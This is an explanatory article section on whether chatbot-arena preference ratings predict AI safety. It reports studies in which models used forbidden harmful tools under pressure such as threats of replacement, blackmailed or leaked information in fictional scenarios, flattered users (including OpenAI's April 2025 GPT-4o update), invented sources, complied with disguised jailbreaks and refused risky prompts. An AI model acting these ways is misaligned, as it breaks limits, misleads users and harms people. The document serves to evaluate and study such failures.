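The calculations so far assume a fixed mix of prompts, but people may ask fewer risky questions if they expect a refusal. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) accounts for this with an economic model estimated from LMArena's votes. Users in the model choose whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and pick the language model that would serve them best given the chance of a refusal. Kireyev and Vitorino then simulate how different refusal policies would change each language model's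 market share.

One study finds that proprietary models give better answers than open-source models and have larger market shares, but refuse more often. This lets weaker open-source models compete for users who send risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same policy, the open-source models would lose that advantage and the market could become more concentrated.

Refusals can change the rating gap between two models. Suppose a proprietary model wins 60% of battles against an open-source rival on safe prompts but only 30% on risky ones, because it often refuses them. If both models had to refuse every risky prompt, those battles would end in ties.

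| Share of risky prompts | Lead under separate policies | Lead if both refuse risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 points | 67 points |
| 20% | 28 points | 56 points |

The proprietary model's lead grows in both cases, although its answers have not improved. If users then stopped sending risky prompts altogether, the lead would rise to 70 points.

Kireyev and Vitorino's market shares come from a simulation. Real customers' choices, unlike Arena users' votes, depend on price, habit and the other products a company offers. The votes are better evidence of how people react to refusals than of how many customers a company would gain or lose.

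### A ranking without refusals

Arena counts battles with refusals in its overall ranking, but it has also ranked models without those battles. Its post *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* lists a category called "Exclude Refusal", which leaves out every battle in which at least one model refused. Arena identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't assist".

Comparing two models' overall rating gap with their gap in the category without refusals gives a rough estimate of how much refusals contribute. If one model leads by 12 points overall and by 5 in that category, about 7 points of its lead may come from refusals.

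The estimate has several weaknesses. A keyword search misses refusals in unusual wording and can wrongly flag an ordinary answer, such as a story in which a character says "I can't assist". It also mixes ethical refusals with technical ones, so a model that lacks live data can look as cautious as one that declines dangerous requests. Removing the flagged battles also changes the mix of prompts by dropping those that provoke refusals. If one model complied with a dangerous request and the other refused, removing that battle also removes evidence that the two behaved differently.

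## Does a gap predict safer behaviour?

Safety covers several kinds of behaviour, and voters don't treat them all alike. For each kind, the table gives an example of a failure and its likely effect on a vote. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

| Property | Example of a failure | Likely effect on a vote |
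|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The model helps a user plan a fraud | The user asked for the help and prefers it |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The user disguises the request as a film script, and the model complies | The user again prefers the help |
| Honesty | The model invents a source for a claim | None, unless the user checks |
| Avoiding sycophancy | The model agrees with the user's mistaken opinion | The user may enjoy the agreement or dislike the flattery |
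| Avoiding harmful errors | The model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | A user who notices votes against it |

Only the last row gives a clear reason to expect the higher-rated model to be safer, and that reason depends on voters noticing the error. Refusals lose votes, so the first two rows give reason to expect the higher-rated model to be less safe, although dangerous requests are too rare on Arena to change a rating much. Jung and colleagues warn that votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward correctness, honesty and safety.

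### Are more capable models safer?

Ratings partly track ability, so a higher-rated model could be safer because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how safety scores relate to capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weights that best captured the differences between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. They also included Chatbot Arena, because many researchers treated its ratings as a measure of how well a model matches human wishes. On all the safety benchmarks, a higher score means a safer model.

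| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
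| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so Arena, at 0.62, was much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress in safety. Scores on safety tests of what a model knows about ethics or facts rose with capability, but scores on tests of how it tends to behave often did not. For example, more capable models were considerably more sycophantic.

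These figures leave open how Arena ratings relate to each safety test. If r is the correlation of ratings with capability and s is the correlation of a safety test with capability, and both come from the same models, the correlation between ratings and the safety test must lie within

r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

For TruthfulQA, this gives a range of 0.05 to 0.96, so higher-rated models should have done at least slightly better. For sycophancy, the range is −1.00 to 0.17, so higher-rated models could have been anywhere from much more sycophantic to slightly less.

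The models in that study, such as Llama 3 70B, are now old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar analysis on models released in 2024 and 2025, then added newer ones. It measured capability with the MMLU and GPQA tests. One of its safety tests used jailbreak prompts, and another put each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

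| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first models | With more models added |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | – |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

Capability predicted success on ordinary tasks but did not consistently predict either safety outcome. The changes between the two columns could be due to chance. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter. Each developer contributed only a few models, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

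A weak model can look safe because it fails at harmful tasks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful instructions and scores how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones, Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 4% of the safe records as safe.

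Safety benchmarks often disagree in this way because they test different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same capability consistently ranked models in similar orders, but correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content were often near or below zero. According to the study, this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, since one safety concept can cover several separate behaviours. But a preference rating cannot predict all of these benchmarks well if they rank the same models in unrelated orders.

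### Arena ratings and actions under pressure

A more direct test compares Arena ratings with a safety score for the same models. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this for models acting as agents, using 5,874 scenarios about computer security, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves. In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, while the other breaks a rule or causes harm, and the instructions warn the model not to use it.

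The safe tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for example by shortening a deadline or threatening to replace the model. Its propensity score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four subjects.

Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' Arena ratings and their propensity scores, which measure how often they chose the harmful tool. Ratings therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in propensity scores (the square of the correlation). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the ranking that LMArena calculated from 2025 votes, had the highest propensity score, at 79%. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a high rating but chose the harmful tool less often.

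The result applies to an extreme situation in which the safe tool never works and a model that keeps trying to finish its task can face 13 levels of pressure, with up to 12 turns at each. Few real tasks are like this, and a model might behave differently if it suspects a test. Sehwag and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 to write and check the scenarios, and these two models had the highest and lowest propensity. Most of the tested models were strong, and this narrow range of ratings weakens the correlation, but readers who compare leading models face the same range.

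The experiment also shows why votes on answers would miss this behaviour. When asked, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, so a voter who asked them about safety would have seen nearly identical, correct answers. Under pressure, the models used those tools anyway. With the same tools and warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools in 15.8% of scenarios when their names revealed the danger and in 59.3% when the names sounded harmless.

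### Do doctors prefer safer answers?

Voters, especially experts, should detect harmful errors better than other kinds of failure. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using 26,804 votes on medical answers from 13 language models. More than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries voted through a platform called MOOVE. For each vote, a clinician compared two anonymous answers to a clinical question and chose the better one. Clinicians also rated answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. A harmlessness rating of −1 or below means that an answer could mislead or endanger a patient, and Elhassan and colleagues count it as a failure.

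Their main table covers 12 of the models. The preference score is a Bradley-Terry score, and the last column shows which models have results on electrocardiograms (ECGs), images of the heart's electrical activity.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | ECG results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
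| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
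| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

Clinicians ranked GPT-OSS 120B first, but it had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Llama 3.3 70B ranked eleventh and had the second-lowest rate. If the scores are in log-odds, GPT-OSS leads Llama by about 235 Elo points. If the two models had answered the same cases, and clinicians had always rejected a harmful answer when the other was harmless, the difference in failure rates alone would have put Llama about 39 points ahead. Other qualities would have had to outweigh that difference by a wide margin.

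Elhassan and colleagues conclude by contrasting GPT-OSS's 18.0% with 7.2% for "a more conservative model". That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clinicians' second favourite, and the confidence interval for its preference score overlaps with GPT-OSS's. This pair shows that two models with nearly equal ratings can differ greatly in harm, which is a narrower claim than that preference and safety conflict.

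The study also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. The direction of the relationship is unclear because the chart numbers the models from 1 for the most preferred. The correlation would mean that preferred models failed more often if it was calculated from those rank numbers, but less often if it was calculated from preference scores.

The figures in the main table support neither reading. Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is −0.06, and the rank correlation is about the same. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible.

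### Why failure rates and votes can disagree

The models did not all answer the same cases. The choice of models varied by medical specialty, and models that could read images received more of the difficult image cases. Clinicians rated 24% of the answers about ECGs as failing on harmlessness, compared with 1.4% of those about reproductive health. The five models with ECG results had an average failure rate of 15.9%, against 10.8% for the other seven.

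Giving models different mixes of cases distorts their failure rates much more than it distorts votes between them. Suppose two equally safe models each give harmful answers to 24% of ECG cases and 5% of all others. If ECGs make up 40% of the first model's cases and none of the second's, their failure rates will be 12.6% and 5%. But in a vote both models answer the same case, so clinicians would still prefer each one equally often. Comparing votes with such failure rates could therefore hide a real link between preference and safety.

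Separating the models by whether they had ECG results only partly solves this problem. The correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is −0.17 among the five with results and 0.22 among the seven without. Other differences remain within each group. For example, 31% of answers about pathology failed on harmlessness, but the study does not list how many pathology cases each model received.

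The clinicians' individual votes don't have this problem because each one is between two answers to the same case. In about 5,160 votes, the clinician who voted had also rated both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless than the other, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time, which is strong agreement between preference and perceived safety. Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 46% of votes the chosen answer was no safer than the other. In most of those votes, though, the clinician rated the two answers as equally safe, so the choice had to depend on something else.

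Clinicians' ratings may overstate how often the preferred answer is actually safer. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, and neither the preference nor the harm rating shows what would have happened to a patient. A second clinician could remove the first problem by rating harm without knowing which answer won. Arena's users also usually know less about a medical question than a clinician does, so they would miss more errors.

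Style mattered to the clinicians too. Elhassan and colleagues predicted the votes from different sets of ratings and measured the fit on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55, and length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59. The researchers describe the second set as surface features that slightly outweigh safety. But all the features combined reached only 0.73, so the two sets overlap heavily. Completeness can also affect safety in medicine, for example when an answer leaves out a warning sign. Refusals and referrals to a doctor explained almost none of the variation in votes, partly because they were rare.

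As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the losing answer safer or more accurate, then recalculated the ranking. Several models changed places. At most about 6% of the votes with ratings contradict those ratings on one of these criteria, so the correction mainly matters for models that are already close. It also does not adjust for the unequal mix of cases behind the failure rates.

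### When the preferred models fail less

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots with long-term memory, found much closer agreement between preference and safety. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. The study tested two ways this can go wrong. A model may bring up stored facts where they don't belong (called leakage in the paper), or it may bend an answer towards the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective one, which is a form of sycophancy.

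Each problem had 200 test cases, and another AI model judged the responses. A model failed a case if at least one of three attempts showed the problem. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%.

To check the judge, Pulipaka and colleagues had six people compare answers from eight of the models, and calculated human ratings for each problem from 150 judgements in total. These ratings correlated with failure rates at −0.88 for sycophancy and −0.90 for leakage, so the models that people preferred tended to fail less often.

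Pulipaka and colleagues warn that 150 judgements are too few to measure the gaps between models precisely. If the judgements were split equally between the two problems, each model took part in about 19 comparisons per problem, which gives its rating a standard error of around 80 points. Eight models is also a small sample. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests on seven models, but only 0.02 on 18. A quarter of random groups of seven produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Still, the 95% interval for PersistBench's sycophancy result comes no closer to zero than about −0.48, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

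The choice of prompts probably explains much of the agreement. A search program generated many test cases and kept those that most reliably made models fail. The human judges therefore saw the problem in a large share of comparisons, while an ordinary user might rarely see it.

A formula like the earlier one for hard tasks shows how much this matters. Let h be the share of prompts that provoke the failure and let f and g be the two models' failure rates on those prompts. If voters always reject the failing answer when only one model fails, and otherwise split evenly, the first model's win rate is

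P = 1/2 + h × (g − f) / 2

On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the sycophancy cases and xAI's Grok 4 failed 99%.

| Share of prompts that provoke the failure | Win rate of GPT-5.2 | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.5% | 258 points |
| 10% | 53.2% | 22 points |
| 1% | 50.3% | 2 points |

As with dangerous requests, a large difference in behaviour almost disappears from the rating when few prompts test for it.

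The judges also differed from Arena's voters. They read conversations with invented users, so the flattery was not aimed at them. They may also have known what to look for, since the study does not describe its six judges as outsiders and they may have been its six authors, who all helped annotate the test cases. People may prefer a response that agrees with their own opinion, which would reverse the sign of the gap in the table.

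The findings of PersistBench and *Preferred, Not Safer* are compatible. People tend to prefer the safer answer when they can see the difference and don't benefit from the safety failure, but an overall rating also includes many votes in which the two answers are equally safe or the voter wanted the unsafe one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can like a change that makes a model less safe, as happened with an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company warned that this could affect people's mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the model.

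OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some answers more likely. These signals measure whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users, among other things. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

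Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and how much people use the model. The results suggested that users liked the new version. The company's prepared tests of capability and behaviour also had good results, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

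Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the test results were positive, and the company released the update because users had reacted well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is good evidence that preference can rise while safety falls, because the comparison involved two versions of the same model and OpenAI, which ran the tests, admitted the mistake. But OpenAI did not publish how strongly users preferred the new version or how much more sycophantic it was, so nobody can convert the episode into rating points. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI did not establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

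This kind of harm can also build up with repetition. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A supportive reply may be harmless and pleasant once, but the same reply every day for a month could reinforce a bad decision or a false belief. Arena's voters would not see this effect because they mostly judge a single reply.

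OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. A developer whose new version gains points on Arena faces the same choice about whether to treat users' approval as sufficient evidence that a model behaves well, because harmful compliance can rise with the rating, as it did for one model in RSI Arena.

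### Can people vote on safety itself?

If ordinary votes give little information about safety, a leaderboard could collect votes on prompts that test it, as TSArena (The Safety Arena) does. It shows voters two anonymous answers to the same adversarial prompt and asks which model handled the situation better. The prompts cover 12 categories, including jailbreaks, medical misinformation, financial fraud and self-harm. This solves the problem that dangerous requests are rare on ordinary leaderboards, and voters judge answers to someone else's request.

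TSArena had collected only 500 battles when its developers described it. If ten models shared these equally, each would have 100, and its rating would have a margin of error of about 68 points even if every vote named a winner. Within one of the 12 categories, each model would have about eight battles and a margin of more than 200 points. The developers also acknowledge that voters may prefer a confident-sounding refusal to a more thoughtful one, and the site had no expert reviewers.

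AI judges can supply more judgements than people can. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), language models judged answers in several subjects, including safety. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini finished closer together on safety than in any other subject, with Mistral well behind. The top three may be about equally safe, but the study suggests that the models share similar rules of thumb about safety, which would make the judges tend to approve of the same answers and overlook the same faults.

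Pairwise comparison measures only which of two models is safer, and collecting more votes would not change that. Suppose voters always prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. A model that never fails would then win 55% of battles against one that fails 10% of the time, for a gap of about 35 points. A model that fails 80% of the time would have the same lead over one that fails 90% of the time. In PersistBench, GPT-5.2 had the highest human rating for avoiding sycophancy, although it failed 59% of the cases.

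A vote also gives every failure the same weight. A loss lowers the model's rating as much for a tactless remark as for instructions on making a poison. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often each kind of failure happens and how serious it is. It can find out by giving every model the same prompts and counting each kind of failure separately, as StrongREJECT does for harmful compliance. Votes on safety are more useful when no fixed rule can score the answer, as with a reply to someone in distress, and when the voters know enough to recognise a good reply.
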